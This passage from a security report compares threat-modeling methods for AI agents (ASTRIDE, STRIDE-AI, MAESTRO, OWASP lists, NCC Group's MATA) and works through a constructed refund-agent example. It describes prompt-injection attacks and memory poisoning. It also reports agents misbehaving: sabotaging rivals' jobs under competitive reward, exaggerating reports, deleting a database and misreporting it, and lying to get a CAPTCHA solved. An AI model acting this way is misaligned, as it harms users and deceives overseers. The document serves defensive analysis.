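*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE threat types and adds A, for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". The new type covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in the agent's memory or working context), unsafe tool invocation, and reasoning subversion (corrupting the steps the model takes to reach a decision).

ASTRIDE is also a program that takes a picture of a data flow diagram as input. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, each list the threats they find, with the affected component, the severity and a fix. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, reconciles the three lists. The researchers fine-tuned the vision models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with the threats marked.

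In one example, the vision model Pixtral examined an agent with a memory store. Before the extra training it reported only reasoning subversion, but afterwards it also reported prompt injection and context poisoning of the memory. Its proposed fix for the memory was hashing the entries, which reveals later changes, and recording where each entry came from. An analyst could have found the memory poisoning threat in Microsoft's original table, as tampering with a data store. The fix assumes that the attacker is an outsider. If the agent itself writes a misleading note into its memory, the hash will match and the record will correctly name a trusted author.

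The four threats are labeled "attacks", but only three need an attacker. A model can cause the fourth, unsafe tool invocation, by misusing a tool without anyone prompting it to. Bandara and colleagues' tool recommends access controls for this threat, which would help whatever the cause.

The evaluation consists of learning curves and a few worked examples. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of the records, about 200, for testing but report no accuracy for them. They also report no precision or recall and don't compare ASTRIDE with human analysts or plain STRIDE. One model's error on the validation diagrams was sometimes triple its error on the training diagrams, which they acknowledge as a sign of overfitting. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence for their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification."

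### STRIDE-AI: new meanings for the six letters

Two different methods have the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani published theirs in 2021, to find vulnerabilities in machine learning assets such as datasets and training environments. Bandara and colleagues discuss it but credit it to "Zhou et al.", which adds to the confusion. The newer method comes from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, who don't cite the older one. They reinterpret the six threat types as follows:

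| STRIDE type | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and logs users' code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone plants a backdoor trigger in the training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Disabled logs make it impossible to trace a harmful output |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Someone queries a medical model repeatedly to reconstruct patient data |
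| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially built inputs maximize energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A user's prompt gets the model to violate its safety training |

In five of the examples, an outsider or user acts against the model or the people who use it. The repudiation example doesn't specify who disabled the logs. The new meaning of elevation of privilege shows most clearly that the categories still depend on the assumption of a trusted system, because a user can only bypass alignment that the model already has. The assumption is now that the model's training can be trusted, rather than the program's code.

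The analysis has four steps. Analysts map the data flows from ingestion to inference, marking "probabilistic trust boundaries", then go through the six types at each boundary, build attack trees, and choose fixes according to risk. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define these boundaries further, but the term presumably reflects that a model may resist a malicious input once and obey it the next time. The model produces its output at inference, so an analyst who took the first step literally would stop mapping at the point where a hostile model starts issuing commands.

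The researchers tried the method on a test chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. They identified the emails as untrusted input and predicted alignment bypass through indirect prompt injection. In the attack, instructions hidden in fragments of a complaint email told the chatbot to make the customer an administrator and print the user database. The chatbot said it had made the customer an administrator, and it printed a list of names and passwords.

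These harms fit the original meanings of elevation of privilege and information disclosure. Model inversion, the new meaning of disclosure, wouldn't cover a model that prints a database. The researchers also don't describe any tool that would let the chatbot change permissions or query a database, so it may have invented its answer.

They scored risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The email attack scored 4 × 5 = 20, which is critical. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed the email text in tags that separated it from instructions. This lowered the likelihood to 2 and the risk to 10, which counts as medium.

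To test the fixes, they ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80% to 15%. That is a large improvement, but it measures the effect of the two fixes, which a team could have adopted without STRIDE-AI. The success rate of direct jailbreaks, which arrive in the user's own message, also fell from 70% to 10%, though the fixes deal with retrieved documents, and the researchers don't explain why.

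Nobody has measured how many threats analysts find with the method or whether they find more than with ordinary STRIDE. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they have only one sandbox case and that different assessors might score the same risks differently.

### MAESTRO: threats within and across seven layers

MAESTRO appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In *STRIDE*'s place as the organizing scheme, Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, puts seven layers, each with its own list of threats:

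| Layer | What it contains | Listed threats | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core AI model | 6 | A hidden trigger changes the model's behavior |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and retrieval systems | 6 | Someone poisons the training data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | 6 | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and containers | 6 | Attackers use the computers to mine cryptocurrency |
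| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and monitoring | 6 | An agent avoids triggering alerts |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | 7 | Attackers take over an AI security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents' dealings with users, applications and each other | 13 | An agent denies what it did |

Analysts first sort the system's parts into the layers and write down each agent's capabilities and goals. They go through the threats listed for each layer, then look for threats that cross layers, of which Huang lists five. Finally, they rate the risks, plan the fixes, and keep monitoring.

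In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, someone breaks into the container infrastructure (layer 4) and reaches a running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), and the model (layer 1) learns from it in the next update. Analysts can label each stage using STRIDE, but Hernan and colleagues advised them not to get caught up in follow-up consequences. MAESTRO adds a separate step for following those consequences.

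In a few entries, the AI is the actor, and agents may deny their actions, gain unauthorized privileges, or evade monitoring and security controls. But Huang describes the evasive agents as "designed" to evade, which suggests a hostile developer. Huang's example of a cause of goal misalignment is poisoned data. Huang also criticizes older frameworks for neglecting collusion, in which agents secretly coordinate toward malicious goals, but none of the 55 entries in MAESTRO's lists covers it explicitly.

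Huang reports no test of the method. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu later applied it in *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) to a prototype agent that monitors network traffic, looks for attacks and adjusts its own settings. They identified ten threats, assigned each to a layer, and scored each by multiplying its ratings for likelihood, impact and exploitability, which ranged from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion scored the maximum of 27.

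They tested two of the ten. In the first test, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The time between updates to the agent's dashboard grew from the normal 7 or 8 seconds to more than 13 seconds. (Elsewhere they report a thirteenfold increase, which doesn't match.) In the second, they added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent responded by recording traffic for much longer than usual, and the resulting file was so large that it slowed detection.

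Corrupting the history file ended up exhausting the computer, which shows why it is useful to trace a threat from one layer to another. The test also shows how unreliable the risk scores can be. Zambare and colleagues had given this kind of poisoning the lowest exploitability rating, for a total score of 9, but after the test they called it a low-effort, high-impact attack. With the highest exploitability rating, it would have scored 27. The researchers edited the file by hand, so an attacker's effort would depend on how hard the file was to reach.

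The layers leave room for disagreement. The paper assigns each of the ten threats to a primary layer twice, and four threats change layer between the two lists. Supply chain compromise, for example, moves from security to data operations. Separate teams would probably place some threats differently too.

Zambare and colleagues conclude that their findings verify MAESTRO's viability. Their tests confirm two weaknesses in the prototype, but both are familiar types, denial of service and tampering with a data store. They did not compare MAESTRO with STRIDE, so we can't know whether STRIDE would have found these weaknesses just as easily. They also did not test the threats closest to misalignment, such as an agent that drifts toward favoring performance over security.

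### Deceptive and rogue agents in OWASP's lists

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) comes closer to treating the model as an adversary. It lists 17 threats, including "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors". The definition of that threat covers agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". Two of the scenarios have no outside attacker. In one, an agent trades illegally on inside information. In the other, an agent claims to have a vision impairment so that a person will solve a CAPTCHA for it.

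The document is inconsistent, though, because its longer description of the same threat begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints. An analyst who read only that description could easily look for an outside attacker. The separate entry for rogue agents in multi-agent systems covers malicious or compromised agents, whether adversaries introduce them or they arise from compromised components.

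OWASP (2025) puts rogue agents tenth in its shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the review board, quotes the definition, which begins "Malicious or compromised AI agents". A strict reading excludes a model that causes harm through a bad habit without being malicious or compromised.

The list's leaders describe the entry more broadly. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) associates it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck from January 2026, describes a misaligned or compromised agent that becomes an insider threat, and includes behavioral drift among the causes. According to *OWASP ASI10*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, an outside attack may start the drift, but the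 agent's later behavior makes it rogue. This definition is sensible for choosing safeguards because they act on the agent's behavior.

The two lists classify one incident differently. A coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database and then gave misleading reports about it. Sotiropoulos presents this as the example of a rogue agent. In OWASP's longer list, it appears under supply chain attacks, and the causes given are poor separation of test and production systems, tools without sandboxing, and unvalidated prompts. Both accounts are useful because together they identify the actor and the missing safeguards. A team that used only the supply chain heading might never consider what else the agent could have done.

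### Microsoft's guidance and unlikely threats

Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modeling for AI applications, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, does not include a hostile model. Microsoft advises teams to start with what they want to protect, then ask who the adversary is and what that adversary wants. The guidance also covers accidental misuse, such as users trusting wrong answers. The recommended controls include narrow permissions, human approval for risky actions, and checks on output before data leaves the system. Microsoft bases these controls on the assumption that the model "may misunderstand intent".

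Many of the controls that guard against a model's misunderstandings would also limit a hostile model. But a team that planned only for misunderstanding could rely too heavily on the model's own explanation of a request, because a model that misunderstands has no reason to hide its errors.

Microsoft's advice on prioritizing threats suits hostile models better than STRIDE-AI's scoring does. Microsoft warns against multiplying impact by likelihood, because in a system with a huge number of users, an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It advises giving severe threats attention however unlikely they are, and using likelihood only to shape the response. Under STRIDE-AI, a threat with the highest impact and lowest likelihood scores 5 × 1 = 5, which counts as low. A team that thought misalignment very unlikely would therefore rank it near the bottom,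 even if it could do the most damage. STRIDE-AI's likelihood scale also depends on how much skill and tooling an attacker needs, which means little when there is no attacker.

### What a longer catalogue costs

Adding an entry can give the analyst a chance to find a threat they would otherwise be sure to miss. It might have done so for the flaws in the practice bank's AI customer support or for excessive agency in the email system. But each entry takes time to consider, even when the analyst rejects it.

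Bandara and colleagues don't specify which elements their seventh type applies to. If analysts checked it against all 46 elements of the email system, the number of pairs would rise from 166 to 212, or 28%. If they checked it against only the ten processes and seven data stores, the number would rise to 183.

MAESTRO's lists are shorter than that, but the search across layers can grow quickly. Its seven layers make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and Huang's container attack involves three layers. The lists also overlap. Denial of service appears in four layers. This repetition may remind analysts to check different parts of the system, but it may also make them write up the same threat four times.

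Adding entries to a threat catalogue doesn't guarantee that analysts will find more threats if their attention is limited. Suppose a team finds 36% of the threats in a catalogue with 60 applicable entries, or about 22. If the catalogue grows to 80 applicable entries and the share drops to 27%, the team still finds about 22. It may find more AI threats and fewer ordinary ones, which could be worthwhile. None of the evaluations of these extensions measured whether this happens.

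To limit the work, OWASP lets analysts skip parts of the longer list. It argues that formal methodologies can deter newcomers, and instead offers six questions about the system, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory or works with other agents. Each "no" removes a group of threats. Misaligned behavior comes under the first question, whether the agent decides its own steps, so a team with a single agent would still consider it. That team would skip the entry for rogue agents, which comes under the question about multiple agents.

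### Whether the original six letters are enough

Supporters of new categories argue that STRIDE can't express how agents behave. Huang considers it a useful starting point that "struggles to model the dynamic, autonomous behaviors of AI agents". Zambare and colleagues say that it treats architectures as static and can't represent behavior that emerges as an agent plans and remembers. OWASP takes the milder position that analysts must either expand the older methods or map them to AI vulnerabilities.

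The opposing argument is that STRIDE's six categories work once analysts correct the model's role on the diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), from the security company Bishop Fox, partly supports this. It argues that AI breaks "the idea that systems have fixed roles", not STRIDE, because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. Its first example is a travel assistant that sits between an employee and an internal database. The assistant could impersonate someone, alter records, deny having read them, expose data, overload the database, or gain permissions it shouldn't have. The assistant is the actor in all six threats, and each fits an existing STRIDE category.

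Bishop Fox still recommends MAESTRO for agents with more autonomy and outside tools, and suggests using it alongside STRIDE. But its example doesn't show much need for MAESTRO's layers. In that example, an agent with write access to the approval database might grant an approval improperly. Bishop Fox assigns this threat, which is tampering in STRIDE, to layer 4, but puts a nearly identical one under layer 6. The post also notes that some organizations treat their own agents as insider threats, but the "adversarial AI" in its combined diagram belongs mainly to an outside flight vendor. The diagram's other two actors are a legitimate employee and a malicious person.

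Bishop Fox promotes its own threat modeling methodology, and Huang runs a company that offers training and consulting on generative AI. Both may benefit if clients believe they need another framework. Their arguments could still be right, but neither compares what analysts find with and without MAESTRO, so the case for another framework has to rest on threats that STRIDE can't describe.

Most of the proposed additions fail that test. Prompt injection can be elevation of privilege, and memory poisoning is tampering. A model that falsifies its log is also tampering, and if it denies what it did, that is repudiation. The letters identify the security property violated, so they apply equally to an outsider, a hijacked model or a misaligned one. They don't describe how an attack works, and a specific name such as "prompt injection" may help an analyst think of it, which is a reason to add examples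 under the existing letters.

An agent that does harm using authority it has been given is a harder case. In another of Bishop Fox's scenarios, an agent told to buy the cheapest flight books one on the right day in the wrong year because the fare is lower. The agent uses its own identity, has permission to buy tickets, alters no records and hides nothing. It violates none of STRIDE's six properties, but the company has paid for a useless ticket. OWASP's Top 10 covers such cases under tool misuse.

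A team can make STRIDE cover the purchase by specifying more exactly what the agent may do. If a rule limits purchases to the dates in the employee's request, buying for the wrong year becomes a breach of authorization. Microsoft's recommendation to set "never do" boundaries serves the same purpose. But teams can't write a rule for every harmful use of a legitimate tool, especially when the tool sends messages and the harm comes from persuading someone. A seventh category for harmful use of legitimate authority would fill this gap better than one for attacks on agents, as long as analysts are allowed to name the model as the actor.

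## Replacing the model with an attacker, worked on a support agent

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) describes Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA), a method from the security consulting firm NCC Group. The analyst takes the ordinary diagram, replaces the AI model with an attacker, and works out what that attacker could do from there. David Brauchler, who leads the firm's AI security practice, developed the method further in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025.

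MATA adds no threat categories to STRIDE, and unlike Persona non Grata it doesn't require the analyst to describe what the attacker wants. How much it helps against a misaligned model depends on which models the analyst replaces with an attacker, and NCC Group has described two versions that differ on this.

### Following data from sources to sinks

nccdavid begins with a generalized application. A server holds protected data, and both a language model and a public interface can request data from it. The public interface also forwards users' messages to the model. An attacker who writes such a message might get the model to fetch data that the public interface would have refused to release. In other scenarios the attacker changes what the model tells other users, poisons its training data, or extracts secrets from its instructions. Known attacks could therefore reach everything the model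 can reach, and nccdavid concludes that architects should deny a model any asset they wouldn't give to a threat actor.

*When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler's slides for the Black Hat talk, presents MATA alongside two other techniques. One is trust flow tracking, which follows attacker-controlled text through every component that handles it. The tracking continues through any second model added to screen for attacks, because hostile text may steer that model too. According to NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, a model deserves only as much trust as the least trusted source it reads. If it reads the developer's instructions, a user's message and public product reviews, the team should trust its output no more than a stranger's review. Analysts can also calculate these trust levels along the flows.

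The other technique is the source/sink matrix. A source is a system that produces input for a model, and a sink is anything that uses the model's output. The analyst lists the sources along one side of a table and the sinks along the other, then looks for attackers who can put data into a source to affect a sink they want to reach.

In Brauchler's sample matrix, a user's own profile poses no danger to the replies that user receives, but it could lead the model to misuse the component that writes internal configuration. The slide marks a document database as irrelevant to that component without giving a reason, though it also shows that the same documents could poison a conversation. A team that copied this entry should write down why the documents couldn't also cause a configuration change.

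For MATA, Brauchler tells analysts to replace all the machine learning models with threat actors and evaluate how the threat model changes. He also offers a narrower version, "for more precision", that replaces a model only when it receives untrusted data.

In a summary of the talk, Brauchler (2025) says NCC Group has surveyed dozens of AI applications, but he doesn't report how many threats analysts found with and without the method, so its recall is unknown. The firm also sells the kind of assessment it recommends.

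### Which models to replace

The narrow version assumes that a model is dangerous only if its inputs are. This holds for hijacking, because an attacker can hijack a running model only by influencing something it reads.

But a model's behavior also depends on its training, as NCC Group acknowledges in parentheses. A misaligned model keeps its aims and habits regardless of what it reads. The narrow version leaves that model on the diagram as a trusted component when its inputs are clean, so only the broad version covers this case.

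NCC Group's design advice makes this gap more important. The firm recommends giving powerful tools only to models that read no untrusted data. This defends well against hijacking, but it gives the most power to the models that the narrow version exempts from analysis.

The 2024 article is closer to the broad version. nccdavid wants architects to treat models as potential threat actors in every architecture, and gives an example that doesn't require an attacker. A model in a factory decides when conditions are dangerous enough to stop production. If it is "malfunctioning or malicious", it could kill people by leaving the equipment running, or waste production hours by repeatedly shutting it down. Brauchler's summary of the 2025 talk, by contrast, is mostly about prompt injection.

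Some recent papers explicitly make the narrow assumption. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile outside input prompts them to. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats the agent as "honest but vulnerable". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) is broader, since it makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning and allows that an agent may attempt any action.

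*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) considers a system well governed only if an agent cannot exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker fully controls its output. Dantuluri and Sundi have hijacking in mind, but a system that meets this standard also confines a misaligned model, because that model has the same permissions.

Analysts still need to look for different harms in the two cases. An outside attacker usually wants something, such as money or data, so analysts look for a path by which it could reach the attacker. A misaligned model can do harm without such a path, for example by refusing refunds that customers are due. An analyst who assumes that a dishonest customer caused every bad output has little reason to list that threat.

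### The ordinary analysis of a constructed support agent

In this constructed example, an online shop uses a support agent to answer customers and refund orders. A customer's message goes to the orchestrating code, an ordinary program that runs the agent. The code collects the customer's records and any notes in memory, and sends them to the model with the message. The model writes a reply and may also write a refund request, a note for memory and an explanation for the log. The code passes each of these to its destination, and a supervisor reads the log.

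| Type of element | Elements | Number | Threat types for each | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Customer, supervisor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Process | Orchestrating code, model, refund tool | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Data store | Records, memory, log | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Data flow | Customer to code and back, code to model and back, code to refund tool, records to code, memory to code and back, code to log, log to supervisor | 10 | 3 | 30 |
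| Total | | 18 | | 61 |

The number of threat types for each element comes from the table that Scandariato and colleagues used in Leuven. The total would be 62 if we also counted repudiation for the log.

A careful team would find many threats this way. Someone might impersonate a customer to collect a refund, alter the notes in memory, flood the code with messages, or use prompt injection to get an undeserved refund. But in all of these, someone other than the model attacks the system, and by default that is also true of the 6 pairs for the model's own circle.

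### The second pass

Only one arrow leaves the model, and it goes to the code. The code then carries the model's output to four places, so an analyst who considered only that arrow could easily underestimate the model's reach. The source/sink matrix shows this reach by pairing each source with the places where the model's output ends up.

With three sources and four sinks, the matrix has 12 cells. The last row, an addition to Brauchler's method for this example, treats the model itself as a source and adds four cells.

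| Source | Reply to customer | Refund | Memory | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | Customer extracts another person's details | False story wins an undeserved refund | Customer plants a note to approve future claims | Customer gets the model to record a false reason |
| Records | Text in an order note adds a malicious link | Text in an order note triggers a refund | Text in an order note gets copied into memory | Text in an order note hides the reason for a refund |
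| Memory | Old note distorts later replies | Old note approves later refunds | Old note tells the model to keep copying it | Old note tells the model to call such refunds routine |
| The model itself | Model gives customers false or poor advice | Model grants or refuses refunds for bad reasons | Model leaves notes that steer its later sessions | Model misreports what it did |

One dishonest customer could be responsible for all 12 cells in the first three rows (the last row doesn't require a customer). That person writes the message and can put text into the records through an order note and into memory through an earlier conversation.

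The narrow version also replaces this model, because it reads customers' messages. Both versions therefore flag the same circle, but analysts using the narrow one assume the model works for whoever wrote its input. The difference would be larger if the shop added a second model that read only the accounting department's figures and set the monthly refund limit. Only analysts using the broad version would replace that model and note that it could raise the limit for no good reason.

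Going through all 16 cells adds about a quarter to the 61 pairs. The new row contains three general kinds of threat: misuse of permitted actions, misleading reports, and deliberately poor work.

### Permitted actions put to bad use

The model might grant refunds that the tool allows but the shop's policy doesn't, perhaps because training rewarded it for closing cases quickly. The best evidence that agents misuse permitted actions without an attacker comes from *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026). In one of its simulations, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Each agent's written assignment covers its own release, but the platform also lets the agent cancel the other's jobs. Nobody injects instructions or tells the agents to interfere with each other.

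Kanchi counts a violation when an agent changes something that the platform permits but the agent's assignment doesn't cover. She varied three conditions: whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other agent, whether the list of suggested actions included those on the other agent's jobs, and whether the list stated what such an action would gain. The reward was

*R* = (1 − λ)*S* + λ(50 + (*S* − *S*′)/2),

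where *S* is the agent's own score from 0 to 100, *S*′ is the other agent's score, and λ is 0 for an independent reward and 1 for a fully competitive one. With λ = 1, an agent that scores 0 against a rival's 100 gets a reward of 0. If it sabotages the rival's release and brings that score down to 0, its own reward rises to 50.

The table shows how many of 52 episodes in each condition included a violation.

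| Reward | Actions on the other agent's jobs | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with the gain stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with the gain stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The tools for interfering were available in every condition, so permission alone did not lead to violations. The list of suggested actions mattered a great deal, and a data flow diagram would show it as part of the flow from the code to the model. Kanchi points out that an insider could edit the list and cause harm that looks like the model's own misbehavior. STRIDE can treat that as tampering with a data flow. But the list may also be long because the software that runs the agent includes every action by default, which involves no tampering.

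Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 episodes between them. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness, not the limits of their assignment. Kanchi cautions that the samples are small and that Opus 5.5 may have recognized the test. The experiment shows that sabotage can occur in a system whose diagram shows no attacker, but it doesn't show that the other models had hostile aims, since they were pursuing a reward that Kanchi had given them.

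Whether such a violation fits STRIDE depends on what "authorization" means. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) defines elevation of privilege as gaining capabilities without proper authorization. Kanchi's agents gained nothing if authorization means whatever the platform permits, but their actions count as elevation of privilege if it means what the organization assigned to them. A bad refund that stays within both the tool's limits and the shop's written policy fits no STRIDE category, and neither does the plane ticket for the wrong year.

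### Misleading reports and poor work

Kanchi's second simulation shows how a model can do harm through a false report. Two agents each handle a security incident and compete for a single slot, which goes to the more severe incident. An agent can delay its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which is within its assignment, or by going outside its assignment to lower the severity of the rival's.

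She tested two safeguards. One was a reference monitor, a fixed program that refuses any action on a resource not assigned to the agent. The other was a smaller language model that judged each action in advance. Both blocked every violation, but neither could block an exaggeration, because the agent was acting on its own incident. The agents exaggerated in only a few of the 240 episodes with a safeguard, and in one of these the exaggeration caused the other agent to miss its deadline.

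The support agent's model might record that a parcel arrived damaged when the customer never said so. This false entry counts as tampering only if the team reads Shostack's "modifying data" broadly enough to include adding data. If the model denied having issued a refund, that would be repudiation. A misleading reply to the customer is harder to classify, and research on controls may also leave it out. *Kairos* (2026), a system that checks agents' effects before releasing them, does not consider harm done by the agent's response text alone.

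One of Brauchler's slides shows how a misleading report can defeat human approval. In it, a user agrees to a friend request, but the pending command transfers funds.

Deliberately poor work includes failing to act, as when the factory model doesn't stop the machines. The support model might reject valid claims, answer slowly, or fail to pass on complaints. Shostack's definition of denial of service includes degrading a service, so these cases fit. A quick, polite answer with the wrong return deadline doesn't fit so well, because the service still appears to work.

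### What the diagram still hides

The diagram doesn't show when a threat will appear. According to Microsoft's blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*, any given data flow diagram has a static set of threats. The list of what could go wrong may be static even for an AI agent. But if a model works well only until the supervisor stops reading the log, the diagram looks the same before and after the model's behavior changes.

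Chu adds a time scale to the usual classification of threats, running from attacks that take effect within one model call to those that accumulate across sessions or lie in the model's weights. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the slow end. Chu also cites simulations in which agents' behavior diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, but treats this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. At 200 cases a day, the support agent would reach that number in five days.

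The support agent's diagram shows one route for gradual change, the loop from the code to memory and back. It doesn't show the supplier replacing the model with a new version, because the model's circle looks the same afterward.

The diagram also doesn't show whether two circles share one model. Suppose the shop adds a model to review refunds. The new circle looks like an independent check. If each model approves 20% of bad claims, both approve 4% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when they make the same mistakes. In that case the reviewer catches none of the bad claims that the first model approved.

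*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses the same percentages to explain why shared errors matter, and measures the effect in language models. Copies of a model had to infer hidden facts about their teammates in cooperative tasks. Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the error rate from 32% to 11%, but the chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, those chances would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Because 9% is close to the 11% error rate of a single copy, three copies of the more accurate model were hardly safer than one.

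Sharing a model between two components is a problem when one is supposed to catch the other's failures, but it can reduce the risk when either could do the damage alone. If each component fails 20% of the time, at least one fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 20% of the time when they always fail together.

These experiments involved unintentional mistakes. A misaligned model could be worse, because every copy would have the same training. A different model from the same supplier may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

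Brauchler, in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, recommends splitting an agent into two instances. One can use sensitive tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads the text but has no such tools. He notes that both can run on the same foundation model. This works against hijacking because an attacker's text never reaches the instance with sensitive tools. It doesn't protect against misalignment, because two instances of the same model could both be misaligned.

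A team can show which circles share a model by writing the model's name and version inside each one. When it replaces one circle with an attacker, it should also replace every other circle with the same label. The broad version of MATA does this automatically because it replaces all the models at once.

### Turning the threats into requirements

The threats are useful to the shop only if they lead to changes. The shop can't require the model to have good aims, so each requirement has to apply to the code, tools or people around the model.

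| Threat | Requirement on the surrounding system | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions put to bad use | The code takes the customer's identity from the login, and the refund tool checks the order and enforces a daily limit | Bad refunds within the limit |
| Misleading reports | The refund tool writes its own entries to the log, and approval screens show the actual command | False explanations beside accurate entries |
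| Deliberately poor work | Customers can reach the supervisor without going through the agent, and staff check a sample of rejected claims | Poor answers that nobody reports or samples |
| Behavior that changes over time | The team fixes the model version, repeats its tests before each update, deletes old memory notes and tracks refund rates | A sudden change that no test triggered |
| Boxes that share one model | Fixed rules or a person check refunds, or failing that a model from another developer | Mistakes that the checker happens to share |

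Two of these requirements add arrows to the diagram. In the original diagram, everything in the log comes through the code, which depends on the model to explain why a refund was due. An arrow from the refund tool to the log gives the supervisor a record of payments that the model didn't write. The original also has no path from the customer to the supervisor except through the agent, so a model that wrongly rejected claims could also suppress the complaints. A separate arrow from the customer to the supervisor lets complaints bypass the agent. Each new arrow needs its own analysis, which raises the total from 61 pairs to 67.

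The daily limit also lets the shop estimate its worst case. Suppose the tool blocks refunds beyond $500 a day, and the supervisor compares refunds with returned goods once a week. A hostile model could waste at most $3,500 before the supervisor has a chance to notice. The calculation is the same whether the model is hijacked, misaligned or error-prone.

Limits like these work only if systems outside the model enforce them, as OWASP advises. Dantuluri and Sundi make this the central requirement of their eight for agents that delegate work to each other. They also require that each delegation can only narrow an agent's authority, that credentials expire quickly, and that any change to the log be detectable.

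They tested a small program that enforces these rules in 2,000 randomized scenarios. A compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held an unrestricted credential. The size of this reduction means little, because the researchers chose how many actions the simulated environment contained. The more useful result is that the number of actions available to the agent depended on its task and no longer grew with the environment. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

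*Trident* provides similar assurance more formally, with computer-checked proofs that its monitor enforces policy. These proofs don't depend on any language model behaving correctly. Its limits on how much the planning model can learn from untrusted data matter less here, because they restrict an outside attacker's influence and not aims the planner already has. The policy still restricts a misaligned planner, but only to the extent that the policy is right. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges the same limitation in its own guarantee, which doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

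### Whether assuming hostility makes agents unusable

One objection is that these assumptions make an agent unusable, because every useful action could also be misused. If the shop believed its model was an attacker, it wouldn't let the model write to customers, let alone refund them. nccdavid admits that the safest design, in which a model only takes in users' data and returns a response, is "limited in utility". *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that systems separating untrusted content from privileged actions often lose much of their usefulness and need hand-designed workflows.

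MATA limits what a model can access and doesn't require anyone to remove it. nccdavid says engineers in the factory example can keep the model and add fixed checks that stop the machines under conditions known to be dangerous. NCC Group compares a model to an overconfident intern, who isn't allowed to move money alone but can plan the work and ask a comptroller to make the transfer. Similarly, the support model can still propose every refund, and the shop decides how large a loss it can accept before a person has to approve a refund.

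Kanchi's results suggest that limits can even make agents more useful. In the incident simulation, both agents finished their work in all 40 episodes for each of the three models when the reference monitor was in place. Without it, both finished in only 16 of 40 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek. But each agent had a clearly defined assignment and enough time to finish. In a real company, where responsibilities overlap and change, a strict monitor would probably block some legitimate work.

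The objection is strongest for the reply to the customer. Writing replies is the agent's main job, and no limit on its tools can stop it from writing a misleading sentence. The shop can reduce the damage by having code announce refund decisions in fixed wording, based on what the refund tool did, while the model writes only the rest of the message. A hostile model could still contradict the announcement or give bad advice, but the customer would have an accurate statement of the refund decision to compare with what the model wrote.

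## Calculating how far an untrusted model's output spreads

After replacing a model with an attacker, an analyst has to follow its output through the rest of the diagram. Doing this by hand on a large diagram is slow, and it is easy to miss an arrow. A program can do it if the team first records what kind of data each arrow carries and what each part of the system does to that data. Boltz, Hahner and colleagues (2024) describe such a program in *An Extensible Framework for Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Information Security*. They designed it for ordinary software, so a team using it on an AI agent has to decide what the model does to the data passing through it, and the answer is different for hijacked and misaligned models.

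### Labels and forbidden arrivals

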